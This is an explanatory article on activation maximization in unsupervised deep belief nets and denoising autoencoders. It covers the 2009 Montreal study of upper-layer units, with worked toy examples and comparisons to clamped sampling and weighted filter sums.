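# Activation maximization on unsupervised deep belief networks and the 2012 cat neuron

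## Deep belief nets, autoencoders and the problem of reading their upper layers

Activation maximization is a method for finding what a single element of a neural network responds to. A program starts from an image of random noise and changes its pixels step by step to strengthen the element's response. The final image serves as a picture of what the element detects. Researchers at the Université de Montréal described the method in 2009 and tried it on networks that had learned from unlabeled images, including deep belief nets. Three years later, a group from Google and Stanford University used the same idea on a far larger network and obtained a blurred picture of a cat's face from an element that became famous as the "cat neuron". How much anyone can learn from such a picture depends on what the elements compute and how the networks learned.

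### Units, weights and filters

The elements are called units, and they stand in layers. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. For inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and bias b:

total input = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

output = σ(total input), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A total input of 0 gives 0.5, an input of 5 gives 0.993 and an input of −5 gives 0.007. A unit's activation is the number it returns for a given image, though usage varies. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) applies the word to the total input, before the sigmoid, while *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*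 (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) applies it to the unit's expected value, after the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid always increases, the same image maximizes both, but comparisons of strength between units can depend on which one is used.

The inputs to the first layer are pixels. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits in this literature, has images of 28 × 28 pixels, so a first-layer unit has 784 weights, one for each pixel. Arranged on the same grid, with positive weights light and negative weights dark, the weights form an image called the unit's filter. The filter shows exactly which pattern activates the unit most, because among all images of a fixed overall strength (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values), the one proportional to the filter gives the largest total input, as Erhan and colleagues point out. Filters learned from digits often look like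 pen strokes, and those learned from patches of natural photographs often look like short edges at a particular angle.

A third-layer unit also has weights, but they attach to second-layer units, so they cannot be laid out on a pixel grid. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review of the field, notes that a stack of linear operations is itself one linear operation. Without the sigmoids, multiplying the weights through from layer to layer would therefore give the third-layer unit its own filter over the pixels. The sigmoids prevent this. The slope of a sigmoid is 0.25 at a total input of 0 and less than 0.01 at a total input of 5, so a change in one pixel may pass through a first-layer unit at a quarter of its strength or hardly at all, depending on the other pixels. A third-layer unit can respond strongly to a stroke on the left or a stroke on the right but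 weakly to both together, which no single grid of 784 weights can do.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

The building block of a deep belief net is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probabilistic model with two layers. The visible units hold the image and the hidden units hold features of it. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and the restriction is that no two units in the same layer connect. In the basic version all units are either on (1) or off (0). Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives each joint state of visible units v and hidden units h an energy:

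E(v,h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are biases and wᵢⱼ is the weight between pixel i and hidden unit j. The probability of a state is e^(−E(v,h)) / Z, so low energy means high probability, and a positive weight makes its pixel and hidden unit more likely to be on together. The constant Z is the sum of e^(−E(v,h)) over every possible state, which has 2^1284 terms for 784 pixels and 500 hidden units.

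The conditional probabilities, by contrast, are easy. Once the image is fixed, the hidden units are independent of one another, and the same holds for the pixels once the hidden units are fixed:

p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

p(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(aᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼwᵢⱼ)

The first formula is the one for the ordinary unit described above. A trained RBM can therefore be used as a layer of an ordinary network, which makes activation maximization possible on a deep belief net. For photographs, whose pixels are not binary, Lee and colleagues use a version with real-valued visible units that follow a Gaussian distribution.

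Training adjusts the weights and biases so that the training images become probable. The exact rule raises a weight in proportion to how often its pixel and its hidden unit are on together when a real image occupies the visible units, and lowers it in proportion to how often they are on together when the model runs freely. The free run is the expensive part. It takes a long series of alternating updates, hidden units from pixels and then pixels from hidden units, before the starting state ceases to matter. This procedure is alternating Gibbs sampling. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton proposed in 2002, cuts the run short, in its simplest form to a single step:

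1. Put a training image on the visible units.
2. Switch each hidden unit on or off at random, with the probability from the first formula.
3. Compute a reconstruction of the image from those hidden states, with the second formula.
4. Compute the hidden units once more, from the reconstruction.
5. Raise each weight where pixel and hidden unit coincide more in the real image than in the reconstruction, and lower it in the opposite case.

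Hinton acknowledges that this rule only crudely approximates the true gradient, and he cites a proof by Sutskever and Tieleman that it does not follow the gradient of any function. It still worked well enough for many applications. The rule trains the network to model the images as a whole, and no term in it favors hidden units that match categories a person would name.

### From one RBM to a deep belief net

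A problem called "explaining away" made it hard to train many layers at once. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, illustrate it with a house that suddenly jumps. An earthquake or a truck hitting the house could have caused the jump. The two are independent beforehand, but once the house has jumped, evidence for the earthquake makes the truck less likely. In a deep network with hundreds of possible hidden causes, these dependencies make it very hard to work out which hidden units should be on for a given image.

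They got around this problem by training one layer at a time. The first RBM learns from the images. Its weights are then frozen, and its hidden activations for each training image become the data for a second RBM, whose hidden activations become the data for a third. The procedure is called "greedy" because each layer's weights are fixed before the next layer is added. Hinton and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, adding a layer never worsens a lower bound on the log probability of the data. This guarantee does not hold under contrastive divergence, as they acknowledge, so the case for adding layers to the networks that people actually trained was empirical.

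Their own network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. Greedy training took a few hours per layer and left an error rate of 2.49% on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Slower fine-tuning of all the layers, with more training images at the end, lowered the error to 1.25%, compared with 1.4% for the best support vector machine (the strongest rival method) on the same version of the task. They used labels in training this network, supplying them through ten extra visible units in the top RBM. Erhan and colleagues made their digit pictures from a three-layer deep belief net that had received only unsupervised training.

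A deep belief net can also generate images. Its top two layers remain an RBM with connections in both directions, while the connections below run only downward. To generate an image, one runs alternating Gibbs sampling in the top two layers for a long time and then passes the result down once to the pixels. Hinton and colleagues held the label unit for one digit on during the sampling and obtained varied images of that digit. They called this looking into the mind of the network and insisted that they meant "mind" literally, because the image shows a hypothetical world in which the network's internal state would be a correct perception. The Montreal group later held a hidden unit on instead of a label unit, which let them use the procedure to examine single units.

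### Autoencoders and denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, serves a similar purpose without probabilities over hidden states. An encoder turns the image x into a code y = σ(Wx + b), a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction z = σ(W′y + b′), and training reduces the difference between z and x. If the code has fewer numbers than the image, the network has to find regularities to compress it. If the code has at least as many numbers as the image, the network may learn to copy the image, and its units need not detect anything.

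Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, prevented the autoencoder from simply copying its input by damaging that input. They set a fixed share of each training image's pixels, chosen at random, to 0. They then encoded the damaged image, decoded the code, and compared the result with the original. With a quarter of the pixels gone, the network has to fill in 196 of 784 from the rest, which it can do only if it has learned how pixels in digits depend on one another. The damage occurs only in training. Denoising autoencoders stack greedily, as RBMs do, each learning from the codes of the one below.

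With no damage to the inputs, many first-layer filters were almost uniform grey patches. At 25% and 50% damage, more of them took on distinct shapes, from local blobs to strokes to a few whole characters. Classification also improved after Vincent and colleagues fine-tuned the stacks on labels. With three hidden layers, the denoising stack had an error of 16.68% on digits over photographic backgrounds, compared with 23.00% for a stack of ordinary autoencoders and 16.31% for a deep belief net. On digits over random noise, the deep belief net did much better than the denoising stack, with an error of 6.73% compared with 10.38%.

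For visualization, the main difference between deep belief nets and stacked autoencoders is sampling. Erhan and colleagues note that visualizations made by sampling from a deep belief net do not carry over to stacked autoencoders. Activation maximization works on both because it needs only a gradient.

### Why train without labels, and what "abstract" meant

Before 2006, most researchers thought it impractical to train networks with many layers, except convolutional ones. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) recount in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors* that training from random starting weights tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Unsupervised training, called pretraining when used this way, provided better starting weights for ordinary training on labels. Larochelle and colleagues found a pretrained deep network among the best performers on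 seven of eight classification tasks, several of which used rotated digits or digits over cluttered backgrounds.

Hinton and colleagues also argued that an image constrains a model's weights more than its label does. A label that picks one digit out of ten carries at most about 3.3 bits, so each labeled example constrains the weights only weakly. If the model has to account for the whole image, each example constrains the weights by as many bits as it takes to specify the image, so the model can fit many more weights before it overfits. Unlabeled images were also far easier to get than labeled ones.

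Early claims about what the upper layers learn were more expectation than finding. Larochelle and colleagues wrote in 2007 that these layers "are supposed to represent more 'abstract' concepts". The later review by Bengio and colleagues describes an abstract feature as one that the network builds from less abstract features, as a corner is built from edges, and that generally stays the same under most local changes to the image, such as a small shift. A picture of a unit's preferred input may show that the unit combines simpler parts, but only a test with altered images can show that its response stays the same.

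The most ambitious form of the expectation was a single unit for a single kind of object. Neuroscientists call the biological equivalent a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex and meaningful stimulus, such as the sight of one's grandmother. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had worked out a similar idea under the name "gnostic" units. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “grandmother cell”*, traces the popular term to a parable that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told in 1967; Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* dates it to 1969. In the parable, a patient wants to forget his mother, and a surgeon removes the several thousand neurons that represent her, then goes looking for the grandmother cells. The rival view holds that the brain represents a complex stimulus by a pattern of firing across many neurons, each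 of which takes part in many patterns. Bengio and colleagues describe the codes of RBMs and autoencoders similarly, with each feature helping to represent many concepts, so the theory behind these networks did not require a unit devoted to one kind of object.

### The cases in order

In 2008 Lee, Ekanadham and Ng at Stanford visualized second-layer units in a deep belief net by summing first-layer filters, weighted by their connections to each unit, and reported that some units detected corners. In 2009 the Stanford group presented a convolutional deep belief net, which applies the same filters at every location in an image, and described its three layers as detectors of edges, object parts and objects. The Montreal report of June 2009 compared activation maximization with sampling and with Stanford's weighted sums. Tests of invariance followed in 2009 and 2010, and the Google–Stanford network,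 which had a face neuron and a cat neuron, followed in 2012.

The 2012 network was a sparse autoencoder, not a deep belief net. It learned by encoding and reconstructing images, with a penalty that kept most activations close to zero for any one image. It had no RBM at the top to sample from, so the Montreal method of holding a unit on and generating images did not apply to it, but activation maximization did.

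## Montreal's gradient ascent on single units, 2009

Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent published their study as Université de Montréal Technical Report 1341 on June 9, 2009. By then many papers on deep networks displayed first-layer filters and compared error rates, but far fewer examined what the units above the first layer had learned. Erhan and colleagues wanted a method that could produce a picture of any unit in any layer, took little computation and worked on as many kinds of network as possible. Of the three methods they compared, activation maximization produced the pictures they found most interesting, and later researchers adopted it.

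### What the method maximizes

The method treats a trained network as a fixed function of its input. Erhan and colleagues write hᵢⱼ(θ, x) for the activation of unit i in layer j, where θ stands for all the weights and biases and x for the image. Training has already settled θ, so only x can vary. The optimal image is

x* = arg max hᵢⱼ(θ, x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖, the norm, is the overall strength of the image and ρ is a strength chosen in advance.

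The condition on the norm is there because a stronger image can excite a unit more without resembling its preferred pattern any better. A first-layer unit has the total input b + w·x, with w·x short for Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Doubling every pixel doubles w·x, so if the product is positive there is always a better image, and the search never ends. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) gives this as the reason for holding the norm at 1. Once the norm is fixed, the best image for such a unit is its own filter, rescaled to that norm:

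x* = ρw / ‖w‖

For higher layers there is no such simple formula, and a program has to search.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) later applied the method to a network trained on labeled photographs. Instead of fixing the image's norm, they subtracted a penalty, λ‖x‖², from the score they were maximizing. For a purely linear unit, the best image is then w/(2λ), which is the same filter pattern as before, with λ setting the contrast. The method is still in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes it in nearly the same words as the Montreal report, but states the objective with no bound on the image.

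Erhan and colleagues maximize a unit's total input instead of its sigmoid output, but they do not argue for this choice. The optimal image is the same either way, but searching on the output would be harder. The gradient of the output equals the gradient of the total input multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, which is about 0.00005 at a total input of 10 or −10. A search on the output would therefore almost stop once the unit was strongly on, and it might never make progress if the random starting image left the unit strongly off. Simonyan and colleagues also worked with raw scores, for a different reason. Their network converts class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so a search can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others.

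### Top images and earlier searches

An easier way to find out what excites a unit is to run the whole dataset through the network and collect the images that activate it most. Erhan and colleagues listed several difficulties with this approach. Someone has to decide how many images to keep for each unit, and then how to combine them or work out what they have in common. Only some of the pixels in each image may contribute to the response, and inspection does not easily reveal which ones. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the methods that followed, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the example of a unit excited by a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. They add that a dataset may lack the images that would be most informative about a unit.

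A search over all possible images avoids these difficulties because it returns one image and favors only features that raise the activation. But an upper unit's activation can have several peaks as a function of the pixels, and a search that always climbs can end on a minor one. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), the paper on the Google–Stanford network, combines top images with a norm-bounded search because top images may reflect noise and the search may stop at a local optimum.

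Erhan and colleagues described activation maximization as new to the best of their knowledge, but gradient searches over a network's inputs were about twenty years old. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, adjusted an input step by step until the network's output came close to a chosen target, and they listed feature detection among the uses. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, credit R. J. Williams with the first version of this procedure. This earlier work sought an input that yields a given output. In general infinitely many inputs do, so the result depended heavily on the starting point, as both groups acknowledged. The Montreal group searched for the input of fixed strength that activates a unit most, a far more restrictive condition, and applied the method to hidden units of deep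 networks trained without labels. Whether the result would still depend on the starting point was an open question, and the answer became their report's main finding.

### The search, step by step

For each unit the program worked as follows:

1. Fill an image of the right size with noise, drawing each pixel independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast the unit's activation rises as that pixel increases.
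3. Add a multiple of the gradient to the image. The multiple is the step size, or learning rate.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation no longer rises by much.
6. Do all of this from nine different random starts and keep the image with the highest activation.

The gradient comes from backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients for training, except that here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. For a second-layer unit with bias c, whose weights vₖ attach to first-layer units with filters wₖ and biases bₖ, the total input is

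h(x) = c + Σₖ vₖ σ(bₖ + wₖ·x)

and its gradient is

Σₖ vₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) wₖ, where sₖ = σ(bₖ + wₖ·x)

Each step therefore adds a mixture of first-layer filters to the image. A filter contributes more if its unit has a large weight to the unit above and if the current image has not pushed that unit onto the flat part of its sigmoid. The slopes sₖ(1 − sₖ) change with the image, so the program has to recompute the mixture at every step.

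A toy example, invented for illustration, shows the procedure at work. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two first-layer units. One looks at the first pixel with weight 4 and the other at the second pixel with weight 1, both without biases. A second-layer unit adds up their outputs:

h(x) = σ(4x₁) + σ(x₂), with ‖x‖ = 1

Suppose the search starts at the image (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1. The two sigmoids give 0.917 and 0.690, so h is 1.607. The gradient is about (0.305, 0.214). With a step size of 1, the image moves to (0.905, 1.014). Dividing by its norm, 1.36, brings it back to norm 1 at about (0.67, 0.75), where h is 1.613. The next step leads to (0.69, 0.73), and the search approaches the optimum near (0.70, 0.71), where h is about 1.614. There the gradient has the same direction as the image, so a further step only increases the image's norm, and the rescaling undoes that.

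The best image gives the two pixels almost equal strength, although the first pixel has four times the weight. The first unit is already at 0.94 in that image and can rise little further, so putting some of the limited strength into the second pixel raises h more. Without a limit on strength, this example would have no best image either, because h approaches 2 as both pixels grow but never reaches it.

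The example also shows that the optimal pattern depends on ρ. If the image is very faint, both sigmoids behave almost like straight lines and the best direction is (0.97, 0.24), in proportion to the weights 4 and 1. At norm 1 it is (0.70, 0.71). At norm 3 it is (0.42, 0.91), with most of the strength in the pixel that has the smaller weight. Unlike a first-layer unit, an upper unit can have different optimal patterns at different strengths. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average norm of the data, which is reasonable because it keeps the search at the typical strength of the training images. Their pictures show what strongly activates a unit at that strength, and they did not report whether the pictures changed at other strengths.

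The same step size worked best for all the units in a layer, so the method needed little tuning from unit to unit. A deep belief net requires a further approximation, because the exact probability that a third-layer unit is on, given an image, is intractable. The program instead runs the image up through an ordinary network with the same weights, in which each layer passes its sigmoid outputs to the next. The image it finds is therefore optimal for this ordinary network, and not strictly for the deep belief net.

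### The networks and the images

The experiments used two collections of images. One was an extended version of MNIST with 2.5 million training images of 28 × 28 pixels, in which a program had generated new digits by random elastic deformations of the originals. The other had 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from the natural photographs that Olshausen and Field had used in 1996. These photographs were whitened, which removes much of the correlation between neighboring pixels and leaves mostly edges and fine texture.

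Erhan and colleagues trained two models on each collection, a deep belief net of three stacked RBMs and a stack of denoising autoencoders. To corrupt the autoencoders' inputs, they picked a random share of the pixels and set each one to 0 or 1 at random, instead of setting them all to 0. They made this change because "salt and pepper" noise seemed to suit natural images better.

Labels had some influence on the digit pictures, although unsupervised training alone had set the weights. Erhan and colleagues chose the number of units, the learning rates and the amount of noise by fine-tuning candidate networks on labeled digits and picking the settings with the lowest classification error. They then made the pictures using the weights from before fine-tuning. The natural patches have no labels, so for those they chose the settings with the lowest reconstruction error.

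### What the pictures showed

On digits, the optimal images grew more complicated from layer to layer, and some in the third layer looked like "pseudo-digits", shapes that resemble digits without quite being digits. A year later, in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010), the group applied the same method to a deep belief net trained on deformed digits. They described a neater progression, from stroke detectors in the first layer to detectors of digit parts in the second and entire digits in the third. They also warned that a single image does not fully represent a unit's non-linear feature, because it does not show all the patterns to which the unit responds.

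On natural patches, second-layer units of the deep belief net preferred gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, and some units in the second and third layers of the autoencoder stack preferred corners. Corners are stronger evidence of learning than gratings. The Stanford web page *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that units with random weights can also have grating-like optimal images, at least in the convolutional networks it covers. A grating is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything unless it is compared with images from an untrained network, and the Montreal report has no such comparison.

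The deep belief net trained on natural patches also produced a result that bears on how useful activation maximization is. Good first-layer filters for such patches were expected to be Gabor-like, which means they look like a short edge or a few stripes that fade out toward the sides. The denoising autoencoders learned filters of this kind. The RBM with the lowest reconstruction error did not, so its filters made it look like a poor model of natural images. Erhan and colleagues concluded that "appearances can be deceiving", because the second-layer units built on top of this RBM had optimal images that were a mixture of Gabor-like patterns and gratings.

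The gradient formula above suggests how this can happen. A second-layer unit combines many filters with positive and negative weights, and irregularities in the separate filters can cancel out in the sum. A first layer may therefore hold all the information needed for clean edges even though none of its filters looks like an edge. Erhan and colleagues also worried that relying on reconstruction error, which is only a proxy for what RBM training optimizes, had led them to these filters. Other researchers had obtained Gabor-like filters from RBMs, but in the Montreal experiments the RBMs with such filters never had the lowest reconstruction error, and the learning rate used in contrastive divergence seemed to affect which kind of filter emerged.

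### Each optimal image shown to the other units

Erhan and colleagues checked whether each unit's optimal image also excited the other units, since an image that excited them all would reveal little about any one unit. They fed each image to the network and recorded every unit's activation, this time after the sigmoid. They arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and normalized the columns to remove the effect of units that respond to many patterns. The strongest values lay on the diagonal, which paired each unit with its own optimal image. The researchers took this as a sign that the patterns were mostly specific to particular units.

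Part of this result is guaranteed. All the optimal images have the same norm, and a unit's optimal image is by definition the image of that norm that excites it most, so if the search worked, no other image in the grid can produce a higher value in that unit's column. The grid adds the size of the gap between the diagonal and the rest, but Erhan and colleagues show it as shades in a small figure, without numbers. The normalization also makes it impossible to tell how many units responded to nearly everything.

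Reading along a row is a stricter test than reading down a column, because a unit's optimal image may excite other units more strongly than the unit itself. Nguyen and colleagues describe failures of this kind in later networks trained on labeled photographs. An image optimized for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly too, because the two animals look alike. In some cases another unit responds more strongly than the intended one. The grid suggests that such overlap was limited in the Montreal networks, but it does not measure the overlap.

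### Pixels outside the normal range

MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, as do the pixels of the random starting images, but the search can push them below 0 or above 1. The finished pictures show negative values as black, zero as gray and positive values as white. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 for the digits, but the results were worse. They did not regard the out-of-range values as a serious problem, because they were looking for something like a filter, and filters also have negative values.

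Limiting pixels to values between 0 and 1 can hide which ones inhibit a unit. For a unit with two input pixels and the weights 1 and −1, the best image of norm 1 without these limits is (0.71, −0.71), which shows that the first pixel excites the unit and the second inhibits it. With the limits, the best image is (1, 0), and the second pixel has the same value it would have if the unit ignored it. Negative pixels show where ink counts against a pattern, and this inhibition is a large part of what many units compute.

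The optimal image has negative pixels, so the network could never receive it as a digit. It is a map of evidence for and against, not the network's representation of a typical digit. Because it also lies outside the range of values used in training, training did not directly shape the unit's response to it. A unit might respond very strongly to its optimal image and only moderately to every real digit. The size of the activation at the optimum therefore reveals little about how the unit behaves on real data, and Erhan and colleagues did not compare it with the activations that real digits produce.

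### One peak or many

Erhan and colleagues were most surprised that the starting point hardly seemed to matter. Most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the activations reached were close to one another. They had expected different starts to end on different peaks, because a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the pixels. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the responses of these units were more "unimodal" than expected. A unimodal response has a single peak, so every upward path leads to it. The toy unit above is unimodal on the circle of images with norm 1. Every start on that circle leads to (0.70, 0.71), except the one worst image, where there is no direction to follow.

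If upper units really are unimodal, one picture is a natural summary of each. If they are not, the summary can go badly wrong. Take another invented unit with two pixels:

h(x) = σ(10x₁ − 8) + σ(10x₂ − 8), with ‖x‖ = 1

This unit responds when either pixel is strong enough. It has two peaks, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with h of about 0.88. A search from (0.8, 0.6) ends at the first and a search from (0.6, 0.8) at the second. For such cases, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the solutions, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all. The average of the two peaks, rescaled to norm 1, is (0.71, 0.71), where h is only 0.57. Keeping a single peak hides the unit's response to the other pixel. Only displaying all the solutions gives a fair picture, provided the searches have found both peaks.

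The evidence for unimodality is thin for such a prominent claim. In the introduction to their report, Erhan and colleagues say that the search finds the maximum consistently for "all the random initializations tested", but in the results section they say "most". They display all nine solutions for four third-layer units of the autoencoder stack on each dataset, but report no measurements of how similar the solutions or their activations were. In their 2010 paper, they again recovered nearly the same pattern from most starts, this time for a deep belief net on deformed digits. This makes the result more credible for digits, but it comes from the same group and the same kind of data.

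Nine starts is also a small sample. If one start in ten led to a second peak, all nine would miss it 39% of the time. The starts were also less varied than "random" implies, because every pixel was positive and averaged 0.5, which made each starting image a uniform gray with noise added. The angle between two such images is about 41 degrees, whereas two random directions in 784 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. All the searches therefore began in one part of the space of possible images. Their agreement is good evidence that there is one main peak within reach of gray noise, but much weaker evidence that no others exist.

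Later work suggests that a unit can respond strongly to many different images even when repeated searches find similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random starts often converge to similar images in later networks too, and that the same networks contain units with several distinct kinds of preferred image, such as a face unit that responded to both human and lion faces. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for a batch of images at once, each of which had to excite the unit strongly while differing as much as possible from the rest. They found such sets even for units in the early layers of VGG-19, a large convolutional network.

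In the Montreal report, Erhan and colleagues remark that some upper units trained on natural patches resemble complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge or grating at one orientation regardless of its exact position. A unit that truly behaved this way would respond equally to many shifted copies of its grating, so gradient ascent from different starting points should end on different copies. Either those units were less like complex cells than the pictures suggested, or the finding that different starting points lead to a single pattern did not hold for them.

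Erhan and colleagues' own test on larger patches is the clearest evidence against a general claim. When they increased the size of natural image patches from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single solution. Clamped sampling, in which a deep belief net generates images while one hidden unit is held on, also failed at 20 × 20 because the samples fell into many different groups and their average was no longer meaningful. Erhan and colleagues proposed that both methods had worked earlier because digits and small patches are relatively simple to model. They thought that expecting a simple picture of an upper-layer unit was perhaps unrealistic for larger images.

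Their explanation fits the fact that the method failed on patches of 400 pixels but worked on digit images of 784, which the number of pixels alone cannot explain. The content of the patches is more varied. A digit is a few strokes on an empty background, while a 20 × 20 pixel patch from a photograph can hold several edges, a junction or a piece of texture, in any position. A unit trained on such patches has more distinct patterns to respond to, so its activation would naturally have more peaks. The explanation remained a conjecture, however. Erhan and colleagues describe the failure in a few sentences, with no pictures and no details of the networks involved, so the networks for the larger patches may simply have learned less well. To separate the two explanations, one would have to vary the content of the images while keeping their size and the quality of the training the same.

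Erhan and colleagues thought their techniques would probably give good pictures again, even with large images, in convolutional networks, which several groups were then adapting to unsupervised training. A convolutional unit in a lower layer takes input from only a small window of the image, so its input stays about as simple as a small patch, however large the image is.

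## Clamped sampling, weighted sums and how the three methods compared

The image that maximizes a unit's activation may not resemble any real image. Erhan and colleagues compared the images from activation maximization with those from clamped sampling, which they introduced in the same report, and from weighted sums of filters, which the Stanford group had used earlier. Both methods are mathematically related to activation maximization, and the formulas that relate them also show when the images should differ.

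### Clamped sampling step by step

Clamped sampling adapts the label clamping of Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) to hidden units, so it requires no labels. For unit i in layer j, the procedure is:

1. Remove all layers above j. Layers j − 1 and j are now the RBM at the top of a smaller deep belief net.
2. Give the units random states, and set unit i to 1.
3. Sample the units of layer j − 1, given the states of layer j.
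4. Sample the units of layer j, given the states of layer j − 1, but leave unit i at 1.
5. After 100 iterations of steps 3 and 4, pass the states of layer j − 1 down through the lower layers to the pixels. The result is one sample.
6. Let the sampling continue from where it stands, and take another sample every 100 iterations.

According to the web page *Explanation of the digit movies*, the downward pass in the 2006 network ended in a probability for each pixel. A generated digit can therefore contain shades of gray.

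The samples follow the distribution p(x | h = 1), the probability of each image x given that the unit h is on. One can display them in a row or average them into a single picture, the expectation E[x | h = 1]. This method requires choosing only the number of samples to average, whereas activation maximization requires a step size and a stopping rule.

The method works only on a model that can generate images, and fine-tuning a deep belief net on labels removes that ability. Erhan and colleagues made their digit pictures with the weights from before fine-tuning so that they could compare all three methods on the same network.

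The sampling also has to mix well, moving freely among all the kinds of image that the model gives high probability. Suppose a unit is on for many sevens and many nines. Sampling that mixes poorly may start among the sevens and stay there for thousands of iterations. Every sample would then show a seven, so the unit would seem to have one preferred pattern when it has two. Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing is not always good, but they report no test of it on their own networks.

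That omission affects how to read the results. On natural image patches, the samples for any one second-layer unit showed roughly the same pattern. On digits, each unit had one or two groups of samples, and the average looked like a digit or two digits superimposed. These second-layer units were quite specific if the sampling mixed well, but otherwise some of the uniformity came from the sampling itself.

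### The link through Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule relates the images that clamped sampling produces to the unit's response:

p(x | h = 1) = p(h = 1 | x) · p(x) / p(h = 1)

An image is therefore likely to appear among the samples if it tends to switch the unit on and the model generates it often. Activation maximization depends only on the first factor, because p(h = 1 | x) rises with the unit's total input.

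The second factor can change the result. Suppose a model generates only two images, A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. A unit switches on with probability 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. A search for the strongest response returns B. Clamped sampling weights A by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and B by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so on average three out of four samples show A.

Now suppose A switches the unit on with probability 0.001 instead. Its weight falls to 0.0009, and the methods now agree because 99% of the samples show the same image, B.

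Erhan and colleagues derived their link from the extreme version of this second case. They assumed that p(x | h = 1) is concentrated entirely at one image, x⁺. The average of the samples is then x⁺ itself. Rearranged, Bayes' rule reads

p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) · p(h = 1) / p(x)

and the right-hand side is zero for every image except x⁺. The image that maximizes the unit's probability of being on is therefore x⁺ as well, and the two methods return the same picture.

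No real unit satisfies this assumption exactly. A sigmoid never outputs zero, so every image has some chance of switching the unit on, and any image the model can generate could appear among the samples. Erhan and colleagues relax the assumption, saying that the methods should produce very similar results if p(x | h = 1) is concentrated enough around x⁺ compared with p(x). They add that the nonlinearities in a network could easily prevent this.

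On digits, the averaged images cannot exactly match the optimal images, because the optimal images contain negative pixels. The network's digit pixels are probabilities, so their averages must lie between 0 and 1. The networks for natural patches did not have this problem because their Gaussian visible units allow negative values.

Samples and their averages looked like training examples, whereas optimal images looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the parts may describe the unit more accurately, because a sampled image also depends on the other units that were on. For instance, a unit that detects a vertical stroke on the left would produce samples of whole digits that contain such a stroke. If the rest of the digit varied between samples, averaging would blur it and leave the stroke.

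Most averages on digits still looked like digits, so the rest of the image cannot have varied much between samples. The units may have been specific to whole digits, or the sampling may have mixed poorly. Erhan and colleagues do not show the average of unclamped samples, which would have been a useful baseline because even a unit with no influence on the image would yield an average picture, the mean of everything the model generates.

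### Stanford's sparse deep belief net

The weighted sums came from a project on the visual cortex. Area V1 is the first part of the cortex to process visual signals, and many of its neurons respond to short edges at a particular angle. Several learning methods had already produced similar edge detectors from photographs. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) asked whether a second layer would resemble V2, the next area. The paper is from the 2007 NIPS conference, but the Montreal report dates it 2008, when the proceedings were printed.

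Ordinary RBMs tend to represent an image with many active units at once. Lee and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that keeps each hidden unit off most of the time:

penalty = λ Σⱼ (p − qⱼ)²

Here qⱼ is the average probability, over the training images, that hidden unit j is on, p is the target for that average, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used a target of 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second. With 400 first-layer units, a target of 0.02 means about eight are on for a typical patch.

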